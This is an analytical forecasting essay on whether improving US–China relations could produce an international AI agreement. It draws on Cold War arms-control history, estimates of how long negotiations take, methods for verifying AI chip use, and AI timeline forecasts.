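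On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. On 1 December it said the rules were meant to suppress Chinese AI, according to HK01, a Hong Kong news site. Sky News Arabia reports American complaints from the same week that China has not kept a promise to ease supplies of rare earths, and that companies that obey American sanctions could have their assets seized under new Chinese regulations.

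Xi and Trump's friendliness in Shenzhen may even result from the chip dispute. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent by greeting Trump at the airport. It also cites Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who argued that officials in Beijing see a divided American administration behind the latest controls and are therefore working to keep the president on their side. If she is right, the friendliness is better evidence of Beijing's fear of further controls than of trust.

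Neither government wants to slow down. In Shenzhen, Trump said the US opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, VOA reports. China's current five-year plan calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Some Chinese advisers also oppose slowing down. On 30 November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays urging more caution. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, later told a forum in Hong Kong that development mattered more than anything else, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao does not speak for the Chinese government, but his view is close to its published plans.

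### From regular contact to limits

People who think a thaw would help usually expect progress in stages. Officials would meet regularly, agree on definitions, make some easy promises, work out how to verify harder ones, and finally accept limits. Each stage makes the next more likely, but the process can stop at any stage.

The two countries have nearly reached the stage of regular contact, but that contact depends heavily on the present leaders. Trump told Xi that there would be no problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump's term ends in January 2029, well before the forecasts' 2035 deadline. His party also lost seats in the November midterm elections. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested that the leaders start with farm trade, where results are easier and could build trust (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech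 disputes linger*). That might keep the meetings going, but negotiators will never get to AI limits if they always choose easier subjects.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing recommends talks on terminology and risk frameworks, along with joint exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency. Even the talks on terminology could be contentious, because governments often fight over definitions that determine who has to give something up. In the missile talks that began in 1969, Soviet negotiators wanted "strategic" weapons to include American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, and the Americans wanted to leave them out. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have the same problem defining "frontier model". A threshold based on training computation would mainly affect American companies if Chinese companies had learned to match their systems with less computation.

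Easy promises include notifying each other of incidents, keeping nuclear weapons under human control, and exchanging testing methods. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, proposes extending the nuclear promise to Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed procedures for assessing risk. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept assessments of its models under rules written by the United States alone. This objection could easily stop the exchange of testing methods, because the companies with the most advanced models, most of them American, have done much of the work on testing them.

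Keeping powerful models from terrorists and criminals might be easier to agree on, because both governments would mainly be restricting other people. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good precedent, since the superpowers signed it in 1968, four years before they limited their own missiles. The difficulty is *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones, so a ban on releasing dangerous models would hurt China more than the US. Cai warns against using security as a general excuse to restrict open-source models.

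Checking compliance is probably the hardest stage to begin. Satellite images can show where large data centres are, but not what their chips are computing. Inspectors could find out more, but each government would worry that they might also learn its companies' secrets or find targets for a cyberattack. A thaw would ease this fear, but the trade dispute makes the inspectors' task harder. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the American H200 chips it could still buy because it wanted to build its own supply. If China succeeds, the United States will lose the sales records that would have helped it count Chinese chips.

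Even with good inspections, both governments would have to want limits. The most promising areas for agreement are narrow. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. At the same forum, Gong Ke, who directs an institute on China's AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, wants the next round of talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement requiring both countries to test models before release might slow development very little. Whether it would count as substantive depends on whether the text requires tests during training, which would be a way to monitor development, or only tests of the finished product, which might amount only to regulating sales.

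### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

War on the Rocks classifies the 2026 agreements as confidence-building measures because they don't restrain innovation, change the balance of power or include any checks. Judging by what the two governments have published, this is clearly right. It is still disputed whether such measures make limits more likely later.

The argument in favour is that officials who have handled a minor problem together will trust each other with a bigger one, because they know their counterparts and have seen whether they keep their promises. In an example from War on the Rocks, the 1963 hotline was followed by the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987, which took on cyber crises in 2013. But these are all confidence-building measures. To test the stronger claim that such measures lead to limits, we need cases in which governments went on to agree to limits.

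*Détente*, the relaxation of US–Soviet tension that began in the late 1960s, led to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty restricting missile defences and an agreement to freeze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. In the nine years since the two countries had set up their hotline, the Soviet Union had built more than a thousand long-range missiles.

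Other confidence-building measures came out of the talks on arms limits. In September 1971 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents and to upgrade the hotline, using texts drafted by working groups under the SALT delegations. They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement the day before SALT I. In this case, leaders who wanted limits also found smaller agreements useful, but those agreements probably did little to make them want limits.

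Two other changes mattered more. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles by 1970, so a freeze would no longer lock in an American lead. And both sides could count missile silos from space, so neither had to admit inspectors. Neither condition currently holds for AI. Finke estimates that China is a few months behind, so a freeze would be unattractive to China because it would lock in a gap that seems possible to close.

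SALT I also shows that a thaw can survive serious conflict. Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main port, which Soviet ships used, less than three weeks before the summit, and Brezhnev still received him. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, however, had delayed the start of the talks by more than a year. So the November chip controls do not rule out an AI agreement, but they are a more direct obstacle than Vietnam was because they concern the technology an agreement would have to limit.

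The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty better supports the case for confidence-building measures. In November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe as new American missiles arrived there. Talks resumed in March 1985, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. He met Ronald Reagan in Geneva that November and in Reykjavik in October 1986, where they failed to agree because Gorbachev insisted on restricting American missile defences as well. In February 1987 he stopped making a deal on the European missiles conditional on those restrictions, and the two leaders signed the treaty in December. It eliminated 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

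The treaty required inspections on both sides' territory, which Soviet governments had resisted for decades. But in September 1986 the Soviet Union had joined 34 other states in a confidence-building agreement in Stockholm that let members inspect one another's military exercises and gave the host no right to refuse. American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk in August 1987. Nobody can say how much this helped bring about the treaty, because Gorbachev wanted both agreements. But it did give the Soviet army practice at admitting foreign inspectors before it had to let them watch missiles being destroyed. The risk reduction centres, agreed in September 1987, later carried many of the notices that the treaty required.

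Some small steps on AI are therefore more useful than others. Unlike a hotline, a trial visit to a data centre or a joint test of a model might teach the two governments how to inspect a data centre, even if the first attempt covered only an old system with no secrets left.

Choosing two thaws that ended in arms limits overstates how often thaws produce them. US–Soviet relations also improved in 1955, when Dwight Eisenhower met Soviet leaders in Geneva, and in 1959, when Nikita Khrushchev toured the United States, but neither thaw brought arms limits. Khrushchev dismissed Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual inspection flights as spying, and the second thaw collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960.

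The US–China record is weaker still. The two countries have never signed a bilateral treaty limiting the weapons either may build. The officers who met in Shanghai in November 2026 were continuing a maritime consultation that the two countries set up in 1998, which has survived several crises but has not led to limits on either navy. They did not design it to produce limits, which is a fair defence of the consultation but also a reason not to expect limits from an AI hotline.

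### What a thaw would do to the forecast

No published forecast appears to estimate the chance of an international AI agreement if US–China relations improve. The closest is a pair of 2025 Metaculus questions about the chance of an AI treaty, one if the US banned TikTok or forced its Chinese owner to sell it, and one if it did neither. The 11 forecasters gave a treaty a 1% chance with a ban or sale and 5% without one. Metaculus annulled the 5% forecast because the condition for a ban or sale was met.

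TikTok's fate was a poor measure of relations, so the two forecasts don't show that a treaty is five times as likely when relations are better. TikTok's American business changed hands in January 2026 under a deal that the two governments had reached in their trade talks. The forecasters probably pictured a hostile act, but the sale turned out to be part of the thaw. With only 11 forecasters and such low probabilities, one or two of them could also have produced most of the gap.

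The unconditional forecasts did not obviously change during the thaw of 2025 and 2026. The annual rate implied by Metaculus forecasts was 3.9% in August 2025 and 3.7% in June 2026, a month after the Beijing summit. The June figure comes from a newer, stricter question, so forecasters could have become slightly more optimistic, but they do not seem to have treated the summit as a turning point.

They had little reason to raise their forecast if they were using something like the loose test. If there was already a 90% chance that the leaders would meet twice in a year, the June forecast of a 9% chance of an agreement before 2029 could rise to at most 10% after those meetings. If the strict test has a 20% chance of being met before 2029, the same 9% forecast would allow up to a 45% chance of an agreement given a thaw, but it would also be consistent with a thaw having no effect.

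Annual rates help to narrow this down. Suppose that the chance of an agreement averages 4% a year, that relations are good by the strict test in one year out of four, and that an agreement is three times as likely in those years. The rate must then be 8% in good years and 2.7% in the others, since 8 × 0.25 + 2.7 × 0.75 is about 4. Starting from January 2027, the chance of an agreement by January 2035 would be:

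- 19% if relations never meet the strict test;
- 24% if they meet it for one year;
- 32% if they meet it for three years.

Using the TikTok pair's factor of five instead of three gives 15% with no good years and 34% with three good years. So if thaws are short and fairly rare, even a strong effect brings the 2035 forecast to only about one in three. Ten years of good relations, with an 8% chance of an agreement each year, would bring the total to 57%, but US–Soviet détente lasted about that long at best.

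These figures don't show what a government would gain by arranging a thaw, because a leader such as Gorbachev may both cause a thaw and want a treaty. A forecaster should look for events that rarely happen unless governments are serious about limits. Suppose the forecast is a 12% chance of an agreement by 2030, and the leaders then hold several more summits in 2027. If that is 95% likely when an agreement is coming and 80% likely when it isn't, the forecast should rise only to 14%. Suppose instead that the two governments send technical experts to work out how to count each other's AI chips. If that is 50% likely when an agreement is coming and 5% likely when it isn't, the forecast should rise to 58%. The inputs are guesses, but even large changes to them would leave a gap between the two results.

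## How long an agreement takes once leaders want one

Governments that send experts to count each other's chips probably want limits, but they would still have to write an agreement, sign it and find a way to check it. The most detailed published estimate of how long this takes appears to be Oliver Guest's 2023 estimate for the research group Rethink Priorities. Guest put the negotiation lag at about four years. He also gave a 40% chance that serious negotiations would start, conditional on several other things happening first.

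### What Guest was forecasting

The agreement Guest had in mind was much more demanding than a substantive agreement has to be. It would ban training runs that were likely to produce powerful AI systems with aims their makers did not intend. Nobody can measure that danger directly, so the rules would rely on stand-ins such as the amount of computation or the training method. Inspectors would visit data centres, chips would record how developers used them, and members might have to stop exporting AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

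Guest thought that governments would accept such costs only after a risk awareness moment, when concern about extreme AI risk makes extreme measures possible. A measure is extreme if it is very costly or if politicians previously considered it unthinkable. According to Guest (2023), *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, an accident can cause such a moment, but so can a book or the sight of a very capable system, and opinion can shift slowly or all at once. Who needs to be convinced depends on the measure. A deal between AI companies might need support only from their leaders, while a treaty needs support from officials and perhaps voters.

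People may realize how dangerous AI is and still not act. They may also see how much they could gain from it and decide that the gains are worth the risk. Or both governments may want a treaty but fail to get one because each expects the other to cheat. Some groups may never come to this realization, for instance if AI improves faster than the public can change its mind.

The concept is hard to apply as events unfold, because we mostly learn that an extreme measure was possible when a government takes it. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that President Trump has not had his moment. VOA reports that he called superintelligence "almost completely good" at the Shenzhen summit, though he added that it needed watching. Some members of Congress are much more worried. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

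Guest thought it about 90% likely that his agreement would require a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and about 60% likely that it would also require one among the public. He did not estimate how likely these moments are to happen. One country might be enough because it could pay the other to join, but he expected both countries to change their minds at around the same time. He was 70% confident that if American elites had a moment, Chinese elites would have one within a year.

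The 40% assumes that elites and publics in both countries have had their moments. It also assumes a strong push by advocates, with the equivalent of at least ten experienced people working full time on the agreement and a willingness to lose some credibility over it. Guest then split the path into two steps:

- The US and its allies informally settle what they want from China (60%).
- Serious negotiations with China follow (70%).

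Multiplying the two probabilities gives 42%, which he rounded to 40%. He put the allies first because he doubted that China would sign an agreement that left out countries such as Britain, which could plausibly build advanced AI themselves. Wide acceptance of the danger raised his estimate for the first step, and doubts about China's trustworthiness lowered it. His main worry about the second step was that the two sides would fail to agree on inspections. He looked hard for data on how often proposed agreements get made and found none, so both estimates rest on his judgement.

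Guest counted negotiations as "serious" only if both sides were motivated enough to eventually reach an agreement, unless a catastrophe or a point of no return came first. The 40% is therefore the chance of an eventual agreement, given everything he assumed, and the four years is how long reaching one would take in those cases.

### Where the four years come from

Guest began with how long earlier agreements took. He chose five reference classes (groups of comparable cases) and gave more weight to those that seemed most relevant.

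| Reference class | Weight | Mean years | Weight × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on a major category of nuclear weapons (SALT I, the INF Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Richer countries' nuclear safeguards agreements with the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
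| Multilateral agreements since 1945 on security, proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| **Weighted average** | | | **4.54** |

(An early version of his table showed the longest time in each class instead of the mean, so older copies have different figures.)

He then adjusted for what would be different about AI. The largest adjustment was for fear, since leaders who expected a catastrophe would hurry, though they might also stall while they learned which restrictions worked. He thought that language models could help to find compromises and that advocates could do preparatory work. But limits on AI are somewhat harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons, and international agreements have become rarer since the Cold War. He also added the time between the risk awareness moment and the start of talks, which he expected to be only months. His final estimate was four years, with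 a 90% chance that the true figure was between two and eight.

Guest imagined a roughly lognormal distribution, which means that taking half as long as expected is about as likely as taking twice as long. If the midpoint is four years, there is a 25% chance of a signature within three years and a 70% chance within five. Multiplying by the 42% gives the chance of an agreement after the moments have happened, which is about 10% within three years, 21% within four and 29% within five. Guest did not estimate how likely AI development is to leave that much time.

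### Testing the estimate

The safeguards class has a large effect on the average; without it, the other four classes average 2.66/0.8 = 3.3 years. Unlike the others, it runs from the date a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the date its separate inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect, as Guest counted it. The treaty allows about two years at most for this, but many governments took far longer, some because they had little to inspect. These delays are weak evidence of how quickly two frightened rivals could sign an agreement. But this is the only class that includes time after signature, so it is a useful warning about how long inspections can take to arrange.

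Individual treaties also varied widely around these averages. SALT II took more than six years and START I took nine, while New START took about one. New START's negotiators could begin with START I's definitions and inspection rules, and with officials who had used them for 15 years. An AI agreement would be the first of its kind, so the slow treaties are a better guide than the fast ones. Guest's 5% chance of an agreement taking more than eight years therefore looks somewhat low, although the leaders behind the two slow treaties did not fear an imminent catastrophe.

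All five classes contain only agreements that governments concluded. NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated over troop numbers in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 without reaching an agreement, so those talks don't appear in any average. Guest can partly answer the objection that failed talks are left out, because his four years applies only to negotiations that would succeed. But slow talks have more time to fail, through an election, a war or a change of mind, so the recorded successes are disproportionately fast. The 40% has to account for all of those failures, and it isn't based on any data.

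Most of the averages also count from too late a date. The three nuclear ones leave out the time before formal talks or membership began. Lyndon Johnson proposed talks on missile defences to the Soviet Union in January 1967, but SALT I did not begin until November 1969. Johnson's successor signed the result two and a half years later, more than five years after the proposal. The averages for the two multilateral classes leave out less, since they count from the first written proposal. Guest's allowance of a few months is reasonable if both sides are equally eager for a deal, but in 1967 only one side was eager.

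How long the INF Treaty took depends on when the count starts. It took six years from the opening of talks in November 1981, less than three from their resumption in 1985, and ten months from Gorbachev's decision to drop his conditions on missile defences. If a risk awareness moment makes both leaders as willing to reach a deal as Gorbachev was when he made that decision, an AI agreement could take less than two years, provided that negotiators had already done the technical work. The INF negotiators had been doing theirs for years by 1987. Four years is a fair guess for negotiators who start from very little, and the best reason to expect less is earlier preparation.

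### From signature to working inspections

How long the lag lasts also depends on what the governments are signing, and on whether the clock stops at the signature.

| Agreement | Time to signature | From signature to working checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | 8 months from the Cuban missile crisis | No checks; the link opened after 2 months |
| SALT I freeze on missile launchers, 1972 | 2.5 years of talks | Satellites were already watching |
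| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 20 months from an interim deal | IAEA inspectors were already there; the main limits began after 6 months |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 6 years from the first talks | 7 months |
| START I, 1991 | 9 years from the first talks | 3 years 7 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | About 13 years from the first working group | 4 years 5 months |

Washington and Beijing took only days to agree on their AI incident channel, but it could easily take a year to work properly. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies, and that whether it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

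An American president can make an executive agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. The SALT I freeze was approved this way, by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. The Iran deal was less formal still, and Obama never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. Guest thought it at least 40% likely that an AI agreement would start out as something less than a treaty. Avoiding the treaty process would save time after the signing but not much before it, because negotiators would still have to settle the same disputes about inspections. It would also make the agreement easier to abandon, as Trump did with the Iran deal in 2018, less than three years after it was reached.

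The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how long the later stages can take. Governments signed it in January 1993, but it needed 65 ratifications and then another 180 days, so it entered into force only in April 1997. The United States ratified it four days earlier, and inspections began in June. Congress did not pass the law applying the treaty to American companies until 1998. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites that law as an example of how governments restrict private industry under a treaty. The United States finished destroying its own stockpile in 2023, thirty years after signing.

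Guest expected an AI agreement to move much faster. He gave a 70% chance that his agreement would be in force, or that countries would mostly be following it informally, within six months of signature. The INF Treaty is evidence that this is possible, since two motivated governments had inspectors at work in seven months. START I took longer, mainly because the Soviet Union broke up before the treaty could take effect. An agreement between two countries can avoid the wait for 65 ratifications. But INF inspectors already knew how to count missiles, whereas nobody has yet shown that inspectors can check what a rival's AI chips are computing.

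A forecaster should therefore ask when an agreement will be signed, when it will enter into force, and when each government will be able to rely on the other's compliance. The forecasts in earlier sections count a substantive agreement from signature, so Guest's four years is the right figure for them. Entry into force depends largely on domestic politics. The third date depends on engineering, which could take longer than the diplomacy.

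### Draft texts

Existing drafts helped governments finish the Chernobyl conventions in five months. Negotiators on AI now have more to start from than they did when Guest made his estimate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, wrote the 2025 draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Each country would also have to put any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored facility and, within 120 days, hand over a register of those chips.

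It leaves some details for later, including how to define and monitor an AI chip factory and how to destroy chips. The treaty article also gives countries 120 days to locate every group of chips above the threshold, but an appendix expects finding the smallest groups to take up to two years, so a government that cooperated fully could be in breach for most of that time.

Researchers also disagree about how countries should be able to leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, while the institute's draft requires twelve, during which the departing country must give up its AI chips or make them permanently unusable. It is very hard to imagine Washington or Beijing accepting that condition. Finke notes that little attention has gone to how an agreement should end, and that some people see the lack of consensus as a barrier to signing one. None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions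 for ending the whole treaty. An expiry date would let governments sign before agreeing on such conditions, but companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race.

### Which checks are ready

Some checks could begin at once. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. This needs permission but no new technology. Interviews and whistleblower protection could also start immediately.

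Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are being used for, though. Scher and Thiergart found that the great majority of the methods they studied needed years of research. A data centre's owner could show that it is not secretly training a large model by keeping a log of every job and letting the other side re-run a sample. But the re-runs would expose company secrets unless they took place on computers both governments trusted, and no such facility exists. Cheaters could also spread one training run across many small sites.

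A more promising method is to limit the data connections between groups of chips. A slow connection would still let the chips answer users' questions, which requires little data to pass in and out, but it would make training across many groups impractical, because that requires a great deal. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only small changes to existing equipment. In November 2024, they also expected that one design for a tamper-proof processor, which would sit beside each AI chip and monitor it, could be ready for existing chips in less than two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that the field has not kept to such a schedule. Of the 20 hardware mechanisms it reviews, those that a treaty would need most are still in research and development. They include meters on the chips, proof of what a training run involved, and remote off-switches.

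The institute's draft uses an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that could resist tampering by a capable government. Fitting the mechanisms to existing chips might take another one or two years, for a total of three to seven years. Until then, inspectors would need ongoing physical access to data centres, which is what governments are most reluctant to give.

Hidden chips are another gap. According to the draft, smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and American officials would want to know where those chips are before relying on any count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into preventing countries from acquiring chips outside the controls, detecting chips that are already outside them, and keeping controlled chips from leaving. An agreement that does only two of these well can still fail, because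 a cheater will look for the third.

Restrictions on research are even harder to verify, but without them, better algorithms would gradually make a limit on computation meaningless. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification mechanisms. Few people can currently advance frontier AI, so inspectors could in principle interview many of them. Interviews will help less as AI systems do more of the research.

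Delay makes an agreement harder to verify. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 over a four-year negotiation, so work that needs 10,000 chips when talks begin would need about 120 when they end. The institute thinks inspectors could find a cluster of 10,000 chips fairly easily, but that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. If the trend holds for four years, which it may not, checks designed at the start of the talks could be far too weak by the time leaders sign.

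### Stopgap commitments

Governments can agree to pause an activity while they negotiate limits on it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they discussed a ban. The pause had no inspections and lasted almost three years, until Moscow resumed testing. Under the interim deal of November 2013, Iran stopped its most sensitive uranium enrichment and gave inspectors more access, and the other governments eased some sanctions in return. This gave negotiators time to finish the full agreement.

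For AI, the easiest stopgap would be for both governments to tell each other about their largest training runs in advance. The institute puts this in the second of its six stages, before any limits. A signed commitment to do this would be a substantive agreement. It might not require a risk awareness moment, since Guest thought governments could accept weaker agreements for other reasons. A forecaster who applied Guest's four years to any substantive agreement would therefore be too pessimistic about this one.

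A temporary halt to development would do more to reduce the danger, but it would become harder to keep. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI but go on building data centres, so a country that cheated would make faster progress the longer the pause had lasted. The follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. The leader therefore has to monitor increasingly closely to catch cheating in time, and after about 19 months the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the pause.

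Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the pause not worth starting. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact dates mean little. But developing tamper-proof mechanisms and fitting them to existing chips would take three years in total on the most optimistic estimates, which is longer than either pause. Governments could make a pause last longer by limiting the number of new chips as well, which the institute's draft would allow.

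## If transformative AI arrives within a few years

Some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research before anyone could develop and install those tamper-proof mechanisms. Others expect general AI around the middle of the century. A negotiation that began in 2028 would probably be too late if the first group is right, but would have plenty of time if the second is. Anyone forecasting an agreement therefore also has to forecast when the technology will arrive.

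### The range of dates

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. AI reaches this level roughly when an AI company would rather rely only on AI researchers than only on the best human ones. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

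The group's dates have moved a lot in a year. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his date for a lesser milestone, the automation of software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change. At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

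The AI Futures Project's forecasters changed their minds in November mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

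Other people who read the same report changed their forecasts less. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published richer data on its own research soon afterwards and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure.

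METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published in February, gives a date between the two Metaculus dates for general AI, June 2028 and February 2033. In a survey that AI Impacts published in September, researchers who answered in December 2024 gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, says the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Because the answer depends so heavily on the wording, the survey is a poor guide to whether there are five or ten years left to agree on a treaty.

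LEAP's experts give some of the latest dates for AGI. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). To count, a system had to be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, assuming it did, expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these forecasts imply a chance of about 20% by 2039, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s.

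Part of the gap between the LEAP and AI Futures Project forecasts comes from their definitions. A superhuman AI researcher could exist inside one company for months before anyone could buy it, and most of a panel might take a year or two more to agree that it counted as AGI. Those delays could explain a gap of a few years but not one of thirty.

There is some reason to discount the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. LEAP's own survey has an example. METR measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete at least 80% of the time. LEAP's experts expected this to be 3.4 hours at the end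 of 2026, but METR put one model at just over 3 hours before the survey had closed. Still, underestimating 18 months of progress doesn't show that a forecaster is wrong by decades about AGI.

None of these milestones is the same as having decisive capabilities, and Zvi rightly distinguishes the date a capability arrives from the *point of no return*, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A superhuman AI researcher would not disable anyone's missiles by itself, but it could help its owner build something that did, and the AI Futures Project expects that to happen quickly. The calculations below use these milestones as deadlines for an agreement, a simplification that probably makes the deadlines slightly too early.

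### Less time, a larger prize and more alarm

Short timelines leave less time for negotiation whether or not leaders believe in them, but a leader has to believe in them to become more alarmed or more eager to win. A president who wrongly thinks transformative AI is thirty years away has less time to negotiate but isn't alarmed. So the worst case for an agreement is fast progress that governments don't notice.

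The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both optimistic and pessimistic LEAP forecasters agreed in their written reasons that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe because policy has less time to adapt. More capable systems should also cause more incidents, but faster progress leaves less time after each one to reach an agreement. If AI becomes decisive at the end of 2028, a shocking accident in the middle of that year leaves six months to negotiate.

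Alarm has grown among researchers. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" of a world in which AI kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government within six months. The magazine also reports that most people who worry about such risks think they are years away. These people know one another well, so warnings from ten of them are much weaker evidence than warnings from ten strangers.

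There are fewer signs of alarm in government. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in early December three US agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and the government joined eight technology companies in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. This is a serious response, but each country can improve its own encryption without the other's cooperation, so it is weak evidence about the prospects for a treaty.

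### Trusting a rival that is about to become stronger

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why two governments might fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. One of his reasons was the *commitment problem*. If one side is about to become much stronger, it can promise to treat the other well, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is stronger. The side that expects to be weaker knows this and may prefer to act while it still can.

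Suppose that China could hold out for 40% of whatever the two countries have to divide given its present strength, but only 10% once American AI was decisive. There are 10 units to divide this year and 1,000 afterwards, because transformative AI makes everyone much richer.

- **If China acts now,** through sabotage or an all-out race, it secures 40% of the total 1,010, or 404. Subtract 100 for the cost of the struggle and it has 304.
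- **If China waits,** the most the United States can hand over this year is all 10 units. China can count on only 10% of the later 1,000, which brings its total to 110.

Both governments would prefer a deal in which the United States promised China 35% of the later wealth. China would get 350 instead of 304, and the United States would keep more than it could expect from the struggle. But China has no reason to believe the promise. Transformative AI makes this problem unusually bad because so much of the value comes later, when promises are least reliable, and so little of it can be handed over up front.

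An agreement to limit development avoids some of this commitment problem, because it can prevent the shift in power. If the limits kept the United States from becoming dominant, China would have to trust the inspections and worry about withdrawal, but it wouldn't have to trust a dominant United States. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, which would give the weaker side time to respond before the stronger one left. Promises to share the benefits of AI later are much more exposed to the commitment problem than limits are, so negotiators who offer sharing to win support for limits shouldn't expect it to win much on its own.

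Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power that far. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will not let a country destroy a well-prepared nuclear rival's weapons in one strike or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a country with an enormous economic lead couldn't safely invade a nuclear power.

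If he is right, China's position after an American breakthrough would be weaker but not hopeless. Raise its later share in the example from 10% to 30%. Waiting is then worth up to 310, slightly more than the 304 from acting now, and a deal becomes possible. (Nuclear weapons protect a country from invasion much better than from being outcompeted, so 30% may be generous.)

Leaders would also have to believe it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that fear of a rival's breakthrough could lead to a preventive attack even if the breakthrough was technically impossible. Mueller suggests averting an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, or rewarding restraint, for example by sharing technology. Only the last involves much agreement, and the first could make an agreement harder, because a government that hides its AI facilities to protect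 them from attack also hides them from inspectors.

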